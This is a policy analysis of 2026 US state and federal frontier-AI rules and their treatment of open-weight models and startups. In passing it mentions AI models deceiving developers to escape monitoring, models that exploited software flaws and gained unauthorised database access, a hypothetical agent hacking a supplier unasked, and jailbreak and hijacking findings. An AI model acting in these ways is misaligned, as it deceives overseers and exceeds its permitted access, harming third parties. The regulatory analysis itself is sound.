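All three laws define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing a frontier model's weights is therefore a deployment, and the developer must publish its transparency report by then. It is less clear whether a developer must publish another report if it hosts a model first and releases the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The laws require a report for a new or substantially modified model, and the developer could argue that the published model is neither. A large frontier developer might then publish weights without updating a risk assessment that assumed it could monitor every user.

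The security duty covers only "unreleased model weights". A large frontier developer must explain how it protects weights from theft before they are released, but publishing them deliberately does not violate this duty.

Incidents involving downloaded copies are harder to classify. The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. This will rarely apply to an open-weight model, because the licence usually permits people to download and modify it. Another is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which can hardly happen on a computer the developer has no connection to.

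The other two kinds of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control over a model causing death or injury, can involve downloaded copies. A developer must report such an incident if it concerns "one or more of its frontier models", which plausibly includes an exact copy on someone else's computer. It is uncertain whether this also includes a version that someone else has fine-tuned. The developer doesn't have to look for incidents. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers one, and the developer of a downloaded model may learn of it from the news.

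The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what people fear from open weights. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal's use of a downloaded model to help plan and direct a cyberattack on a hospital would probably fall outside the definition, even if the attack killed more than 50 people. Expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons still counts, even when a person is in charge.

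The definition is tough on open releases in one respect. It excludes information that is already public, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk by pointing out that a rival's open-weight model already gives the same answers. OpenAI made a partly similar comparison before releasing gpt-oss.

These rules matter little for now, because few if any open-weight models have crossed the compute threshold. If Alibaba published a model above the threshold, it would have to meet all the duties, because its revenue is far above $500 million. New York's act covers models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, which seems to include a copy that a New Yorker downloads from a company abroad.

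### How industry responded

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress still opposed SB 53 in July 2025, and the California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of technology trade groups that would drop its opposition only if legislators amended the bill. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, and its allies replied that it would impose no burden on smaller companies. That was a slight exaggeration, because the text at the time had no revenue test and would have applied in full to any company that trained a large enough model.

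Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. Between July and September they raised the revenue threshold fivefold, dropped audits planned for 2030 and cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The higher threshold helps growing startups, while the other two changes mainly benefit companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which would have paid for the audits and fines.

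Open-source developers had less to object to than in 2024, because the final law contains neither a shutdown duty nor a duty of care over other people's versions. One remaining complaint is that every state writes its own rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the act as another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. A small frontier developer can manage the differences by writing one transparency report for all three states and reporting every incident within 72 hours, which also meets California's deadline.

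### The first year of SB 53

California has not yet published official figures on how the law is working. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of incidents starting in January 2027, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The evidence so far comes from outsiders and mostly concerns the largest companies.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Fortune). If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken its own framework. The maximum penalty for that is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company just above the revenue threshold and a much smaller share of OpenAI's.

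*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had argued that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The OpenAI case fits that prediction. It also shows a benefit of disclosure, because outsiders could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it published.

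In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Several of them worked on the 2025 expert report that inspired the law, so they are not neutral. But they also think California needs better outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. They list basic questions the state still has to settle, including which companies the policy should cover and how detailed the companies' frameworks should be.

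AI models have recently exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 would not necessarily have required developers to report either. A database break-in that hurts no one is a critical safety incident only if the model deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Developers may therefore not have to report the near misses that would be most useful as evidence.

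*Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, describes them as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California may soon go further. In October, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the state wanted mandatory audits, although lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do. On November 18, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

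Legislators followed with several bills on December 7. One, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would build on SB 53. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that added the shutdown disclosure in 2025. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports AB 1 because he thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what the law should have been from the start. He also supports SB 27, a much more aggressive bill that would limit how much computing developers may devote to using AI to improve AI.

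## The White House review framework of 2026 and its exemption for American open models

While the states passed binding laws, the federal government set up a voluntary programme in which developers of the strongest closed models let officials test those models before release. American open-weight models are exempt. The programme is set out in a public executive order and a framework that the White House kept secret, so the public knows about the exemption mainly from reporters' anonymous sources.

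### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, a week before Anthropic released Fable. An earlier version gave the government 90 days to review a model, but the administration cut this to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners.

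Unlike under the state laws, whether a model is covered by the order depends on what it can do, regardless of how much computing went into it. This partly answers Governor Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, since a small model that is good at hacking could be covered. But the test measures only hacking ability, so it would miss a model whose main danger was help with biological weapons. A startup can work out in advance whether its model will exceed a compute threshold, but it has to ask whether the order covers its model.

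The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model, but it doesn't limit the government's other powers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable and Mythos, and a developer that skips the review has no assurance that its own models won't be treated the same way. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up afterwards.

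### What reporters learned about the framework

The order does not mention open-weight models. Their exemption came to light on August 4, when officials went through the finished framework with staff from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Three news organisations soon reported, citing people who knew its contents, that the framework leaves out open models (Ramkumar in the Wall Street Journal; Axios' *Scoop*, 2026; and POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Because all three agree, the exemption is fairly certain, though its exact wording is not.

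| | Signed order | Framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded; nothing in the framework restricts them once released |
| Review period | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | 30 days, with the model in a high-security environment, limited staff access and detailed logs |
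| Who is in charge | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Axios' sources said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Ramkumar's sources expected it to cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. The accounts also leave unclear how the framework would treat a developer that hosts a model first and publishes the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. An American company that did this would be launching a closed model, but could argue that the exemption applied because it would soon publish the weights.

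Hess (2026) notes in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption is for American models. Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for review. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. The government was considering other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an official warning against using them.

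The secrecy drew complaints from both parties and from smaller companies. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a public records request for the text. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, told Mitchell (2026, *SCOOP*) that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. This seems right, because publishing the test questions could help a developer game them, while publishing the review procedure would mostly help companies left out of the preview.

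### What changed by December

The exemption may not be permanent. Officials told the companies on August 4 that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to Mitchell. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that an exempt model might need a review later if its abilities increased sharply. There is no public sign that either had happened by early December. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework's text was still unpublished on September 10.

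The administration instead added a second voluntary arrangement. On September 29 it announced an accord with AI companies and another executive order, and Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (SI Force) led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

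The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published dates it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

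These pledges could partly fill the gap left by the exemption. Because they bind companies, and Nvidia and Meta both publish weights, auditors could examine those companies' open releases as well as their hosted models. But the published commitments don't require an audit before a company releases a particular model. They also don't cover startups. This keeps costs down for small developers, but it leaves out any that publish a powerful model.

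### From monitoring open weights to promoting them

The exemption follows two years in which federal policy became steadily friendlier to open models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

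The report judged open weights by their marginal risk, which is the risk an open release adds beyond that from closed models and other existing technology. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton led by Rishi Bommasani had argued for the same approach in a policy brief that ComplexDiscovery calls the backbone of the debate. For an attack on a hospital's network, for example, an evaluator would compare what an attacker could do with the new model to what the same attacker could do with search engines, hacking tools, older open models and hosted chatbots. If the new model only repeats advice that is easy to find, its marginal risk is small, even if the advice looks alarming.

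An open model and a hosted one may be equally good at hacking, but the open one still adds risk because nobody supervises its users. An evaluator who compares only test scores will miss that added risk.

The Trump administration moved from tolerating open models to encouraging them. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as the president's AI strategy. The July 2025 plan argued that open models have geostrategic value because businesses and researchers around the world may adopt them as standards. It let developers decide whether to publish their weights. It also proposed giving startups and academics better access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt open models.

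Support for open models has been mixed. In August 2026 the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). A House bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Other bills would instead regulate open models.

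In 2024, the Commerce Department recommended leaving open weights unrestricted while monitoring them closely. The framework leaves them unrestricted but neglects the monitoring. Testing the strongest open models before release would be an obvious way to monitor them. CAISI still tests some open models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then it is too late to delay the release.

### Why favour open models?

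Competition with China is the reason most often given for the exemption, because American open models trail Chinese ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, scored 47.7 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, against 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested the exemption might be a sign that the administration wanted more American open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, however, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

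Startups benefit from open-weight models mainly through lower prices. Any company with servers can offer such a model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. A startup that builds on a closed model pays whatever the model's developer charges.

Supporters also argue that open models make AI safer. NVIDIA's open letter of July 24, 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, says that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a broad community of researchers can examine open models. It warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The sudden loss of Fable six weeks earlier supports that warning. The claim about outside research is also sound, because the experiments on filtering training data described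 earlier need access to weights.

The letter attracted 235 signatories, including Amazon, Y Combinator and, later, OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Many signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the servers. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign (Semafor, *Tech leaders back open-source AI*, 2026).

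These are good reasons to want American open models, but weaker reasons to exempt them from this review. The review is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days. A startup waiting for a free model might get it a month late, and researchers would still get the weights. The exemption would matter more if the review discouraged developers from publishing at all. It could deter a small company that can't afford a high-security environment or fears what officials might do with an alarming result.

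### The case against the exemption

Under the framework, the government tests models that their developers can still withdraw or repair, but exempts American open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The developer of an open-weight model would benefit more from a warning before release, because it couldn't fix the model afterwards as Anthropic fixed Fable.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei finds open models harder to keep safe for this reason. MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that publishing weights is a business decision that shouldn't change a company's duties, and wants Congress to include open models explicitly if it makes the review permanent and mandatory.

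David Sacks, who advises the administration, replied that greater scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release open models. Closed developers have a commercial interest in seeing their open rivals burdened, which is a reason to distrust special restrictions on open models. But MacCarthy is asking for open models to get the same review that closed models already get, and the current unequal treatment favours open models.

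The reported clause about released models is compatible with a common rule. It protects people who already have the weights, and the government could keep that protection while testing new models before publication. The test would be useful even if officials couldn't block a release. The June order also created a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. With a month's notice, its members could use a new open model to find and fix some weaknesses in hospital software before attackers had the model.

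### Do open models trail far enough behind?

Defenders of the exemption can reply that open models are not yet dangerous enough to need a review. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote that these models did not yet match the most advanced American systems. In hacking, the most relevant ability here, the best open models were about six to seven months behind in October. Those models are Chinese, so American open models are probably further behind.

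That gap is real but short. If it holds, an open-weight model with the hacking ability that Fable and Mythos had in June 2026 would appear in December or January, though an American one might take some months longer. The government was worried enough about that ability to shut down two hosted models, so it is hard to see why an open model with the same ability should go untested.

A delay reduces the danger somewhat, because defenders can use the closed models first and fix flaws before a later open model can exploit them. By the marginal-risk test, a model released six months behind the frontier is therefore less dangerous than one released at the frontier. How much less depends on how quickly organisations install updates, and a small hospital may take much longer than a bank.

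The reply is also weak because American open models don't need an exemption if they are well below the threshold for a covered model. The exemption matters only when one of them reaches the threshold, and by then the argument that they trail behind no longer applies.

Defenders could argue that the exemption gives developers certainty. The threshold is classified, so without an exemption every developer of an open model would have to ask the government whether it was covered. That is a fair concern for startups, but most of them wouldn't have to ask if there were a simple public rule, such as exempting models that score below an existing open model on published hacking tests.

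The choice of threshold also affects which open models are covered. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best current model, a model that stays six months behind will never qualify, even after it passes the level that once caused alarm. A threshold set at a fixed level of hacking ability would cover open models as they reached it, and the government could raise that level as defences improved.

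### The Manhattan Institute's proposed trade

On October 23, 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a way to increase the number of American open models. The leading AI companies were asking Congress for protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so they could work together against security threats, including the theft of their models and distillation by Chinese rivals. Under the proposal, a company that accepted this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation.

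The institute says Chinese models are popular partly because American releases are irregular, which leaves developers unable to plan. It also cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were much easier than American ones to hijack and to jailbreak, which means using prompts to get past a model's safeguards. A determined user can remove an open model's safeguards anyway, so jailbreaking matters less than it would for a closed model. But hijacking is a serious concern for a startup, because an outsider could take control of a product built on the model.

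This arrangement is better than the exemption in one important respect, because models are evaluated before their weights are public. Startups would get a steady supply of free models and bear none of the evaluation costs. But the deal would apply only to companies that wanted the antitrust protection. Nvidia already publishes its models and might see no reason to join, in which case its releases could still go untested.

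The schedule also creates a tension between winning users and limiting risk. An American release will draw developers away from Qwen and Kimi only if it is about as good, so it can't be much more than half a year behind the closed frontier. A company that published only two-year-old models would add almost no marginal risk but win few users. The evaluations would therefore matter most for the releases that served the policy's purpose, and the company would already have promised to publish those by a certain date. For the trade to work, a failed evaluation must stop the release, and the company must still keep its antitrust protection. Otherwise both the company and the government would have a reason to want every model to pass.

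## The federal bills of 2026: emergency halts, licences and liability for released models

Several bills in Congress would go further than the White House's voluntary programme and let the government halt or refuse a release. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, had no exemption for open models when its sponsors introduced it in July. None of these bills had become law by early December. Any still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse unless a member reintroduces them.

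### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have let developers release models without the government's approval, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, and smaller ones would have had lighter reporting duties.

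Unlike the state laws, the draft excluded developers with $50 million or less in revenue even from its basic category of "frontier developer", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The essay *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* objected that a lab could be very large and have no revenue, and gave Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as its example.

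Obernolte and Trahan then developed the draft's frontier provisions into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The act covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations and sorts them into three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
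| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Pay a licensed verifier to assess its safety work continuously |

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds for a large developer average about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year over three years. A startup that trained a frontier model, spent $400 million a year and earned $20 million a year would therefore be a large developer under the Act but not under the state laws, whose threshold is $500 million in yearly revenue.

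Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and "not the startups" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). He is right about nearly all startups, because few will ever train a model this large, but not about the best-funded ones.

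A developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold to move up a tier, so a lab that spends billions and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier. It would have to publish a report on its model but would not need a safety framework or audit. This narrows the gap in the June draft but does not close it. The same rule would exempt a non-profit that trained a large model to give it away from the framework and audit requirements.

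The lowest tier has few duties, but under the July text a frontier developer of any size could owe up to $1 million for each day it violates them. A startup that published its report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

It therefore also matters more whether fine-tuning makes a startup a frontier developer. The bill defines the term in much the same words as Illinois, so the startup could make the same argument that only its own training counts. But a startup that lost this argument in Illinois would owe a short report, while under the FRONTIER Act it could also owe millions of dollars.

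Officials could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This addresses the founders' complaint about SB 1047, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover models trained with less compute if they became dangerous.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires when weights are published

The July text lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can count as a substantial modification, while the state laws leave this open. A company that hosts a model and later publishes its weights would have to publish a new report if the change required a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for this.

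The bill also covers more of the harm that people fear from open weights. Unlike the state laws, it counts help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" as a catastrophic risk even if a person is in charge. The definition could cover a model that a criminal downloaded and used to write software that crippled hospitals, if the attack could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

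Developers would also have to report more kinds of incident, because unauthorised modification of a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if it harmed nobody. A developer whose licence forbids military use, for example, might have to file a report if it learned that an army had fine-tuned its model. Developers that use permissive licences would rarely have to file such reports.

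### What an emergency order could stop

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close to wait. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with new findings.

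This procedure would give hosted developers, and the startups that depend on them, more protection than Anthropic had in June. The bill makes the procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have had a hearing and could eventually have gone to court. The government might still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

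Now suppose the model is open-weight, and testers find the hospital hazard 30 days after release. An order would require the developer to turn off its own service and take down its download page. It would also bind anyone who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer. This probably includes a site such as Hugging Face while it hosts the developer's own page, but probably not a company that downloaded the weights earlier and sells access to its own copy, because that company acts independently.

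The order would extend to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and to new models trained largely on its outputs. This wouldn't add to the people bound by the order, so the sensible reading is that the developer can't avoid an order by making small changes to its model and releasing it again. An unrelated startup could keep running its own fine-tuned version.

An order might then do some harm, because customers of the closed service would move to other hosts or to their own machines, where perhaps nobody monitors what they do. The developer could cite this when applying to have the order lifted. The Secretary must lift it if the developer's own deployment would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could argue that reopening a monitored service adds nothing to the danger from copies already in circulation.

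A drafting flaw would also give the developer an argument. The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and the developer could argue that releasing the weights makes everything the model can explain publicly available. A court would probably reject this argument, because the bill's separate exclusion for public information applies only to sources "other than a foundation model". Congress could remove the doubt by using the same words in both places.

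Emergency orders would therefore be most useful before publication. The Secretary could target "particular means or channels of access", so an order could block release of the weights without affecting the hosted service. But the government would have to learn of the danger before release. Licensed verifiers would monitor very large developers and would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A developer in the lowest tier, however, could publish its report with the weights, which would leave no time for an order. Requiring the report a few weeks earlier would fix this with little burden on a startup.

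On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which revives the shutdown duty. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability. The duty should cover only copies the developer controls, a limit California added to SB 1047.

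### The fight over state laws

Federal preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Its supporters often cite startups and open-source developers. Ball, a policy writer who drafted his own federal statute, argued that a patchwork of state rules impedes competition, "particularly for startups and open-source communities".

Ball's argument is weak when applied to frontier laws. Small developers have few or no duties under the three state laws, so large developers would get most of the savings from a single federal rule. The argument would be stronger against a future state law with a low threshold.

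The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The ban would have protected every AI developer, including those whose models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not have required a safety report from the developer of a smaller open-weight model, even though the federal bill required none.

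However, the list of forbidden subjects did not include shutdown or liability. California could apparently have passed another shutdown duty like the one in SB 1047, and any state could have made developers pay for the damage their models cause. The preemption would therefore have blocked milder state rules while still allowing the ones that open-source developers have most reason to worry about.

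Supporters of regulation disagreed among themselves about preemption, and so did Republicans. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that its preemption made it harmful overall. The Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a group of senators was still negotiating a bill that combined preemption with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for minimum federal rules that states could add to.

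By December the advocacy groups had largely got their way in the House. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that neither Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act nor its two main rivals preempt stronger state laws. The change may be why Obernolte, who introduced the July version, had not joined the new bill, though he was still talking to Trahan. Under the revision, a small frontier developer would have to follow both federal and state rules, but a single document could probably meet all the requirements for the simplest reports.

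### Permission before release: the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

The competing proposals are the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
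|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Power over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model | Developer needs approval before release |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

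Open-source developers can object that bills like these would make publishing a model depend on federal permission. That is true of the MONITOR Act for any model it covers. The SAFE AI Act works more like a veto, which lets a release go ahead if the government does nothing, whereas a licence system keeps the model unreleased until the government approves it. The difference matters to a startup, which has less money to operate on while an agency decides.

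In practice, the veto may work much like a licence. Under the SAFE AI Act, models have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators test them before the developer uses them internally or releases them. A developer that published weights before getting the results would take a large legal risk.

The sponsors presented the power to halt models as narrow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and Maloy said that developers should show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. Neither mentioned open-weight models, though Maloy's principle applies especially to them. Jacobs was defending only the emergency power, so her argument doesn't answer objections to routine testing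 and blocking before release.

Another objection, that the SAFE AI Act would make labs liable for versions of their models that other people fine-tune, seems not to hold for deliberate attacks. Hashim and colleagues describe the Act's liability rule as covering unintended actions that developers' models take against third parties. That most naturally describes an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers when nobody asked it to, rather than a criminal who fine-tunes a model and uses it to attack a hospital, because the criminal intends the attack.

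Liability is harder to assign when a startup fine-tunes an open model into an office assistant that then hacks a supplier without being told to. It would depend on whether the assistant still counts as the original lab's model. A fair rule would assign liability according to whether the dangerous behaviour was already present in the published weights or came from the startup's training. The final bill should state the rule explicitly, because neither company can buy sensible insurance without knowing which of them is liable.

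How quickly the government can test models also matters to small developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on proposals from OpenAI, points out that mandatory testing depends on CAISI having enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Government testing might also save a startup the cost of a private assessor, but if there were too few government evaluators, the startup could have to wait behind OpenAI and Google.

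Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make blocking a model much harder. The government would have to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A court hearing would protect a startup from a hasty or political decision, but it suits open weights badly. A developer could publish them before the hearing, and copies would remain in circulation even if the government later won. A short automatic pause on release during the case would prevent this.

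### The ARCH Act: five years of liability for published weights

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has written a model bill for state legislatures that relies on liability instead of permission. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make a frontier developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so it would have to pay even if it had been careful. Catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage over a year, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

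A special clause makes the developer of an open-weight model liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any deployment of the weights, or any model derived from them, within five years of release.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights in March 2027. In 2029 a startup fine-tunes it to manage computer networks and removes some of the model's refusals. In October 2030, during the fourth year after release, criminals use the startup's version to shut down hospitals across a state.

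The shutdown of the hospitals would probably count as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, even if nobody died. The five years run from the lab's release, not from the startup's fine-tuning, so the harm falls within the period. The lab would probably fail if it argued that it could not have foreseen the harm, because everyone in the field knows that people remove refusals from open models. It would have a better argument if the criminals had relied on a training method that nobody had imagined in 2027. A worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss might help show what was foreseeable, but careful testing would not be a defence by itself.

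In this example, only the lab would be liable under the ARCH Act. The startup would owe nothing under the act because it never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and is independent of the lab, though victims could still sue it for negligence under ordinary law. The lab could not use its licence to make the startup cover the lab's losses under the act, because the act voids such terms. If another frontier developer had also done substantial training on the model, victims could collect the whole sum from either company, and the two could then divide it according to each one's contribution to the harm.

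If the attack came in 2033 instead, the lab's liability would be uncertain. The open-weight clause would no longer apply, but the act's general rule makes frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm from their models and has no five-year limit. The act also counts a company that released weights as part of the "chain of development". Courts usually apply a specific rule over a general one. If they did so here, the lab would not be liable, and the act would in one way be more lenient to open developers than to closed ones, whose liability doesn't end after five years or depend on foreseeability.

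The compute test covers any developer that has ever carried out a training run above the threshold, even if the model it published was trained with less compute. OpenAI could therefore be liable for a small open-weight model capable of catastrophic harm, while a Chinese startup that had never passed 10^26 operations would not be liable for a stronger one. The figure is in brackets in the model bill, so each state could choose its own, but a lower figure would bring in smaller companies because the act has no revenue test to protect them.

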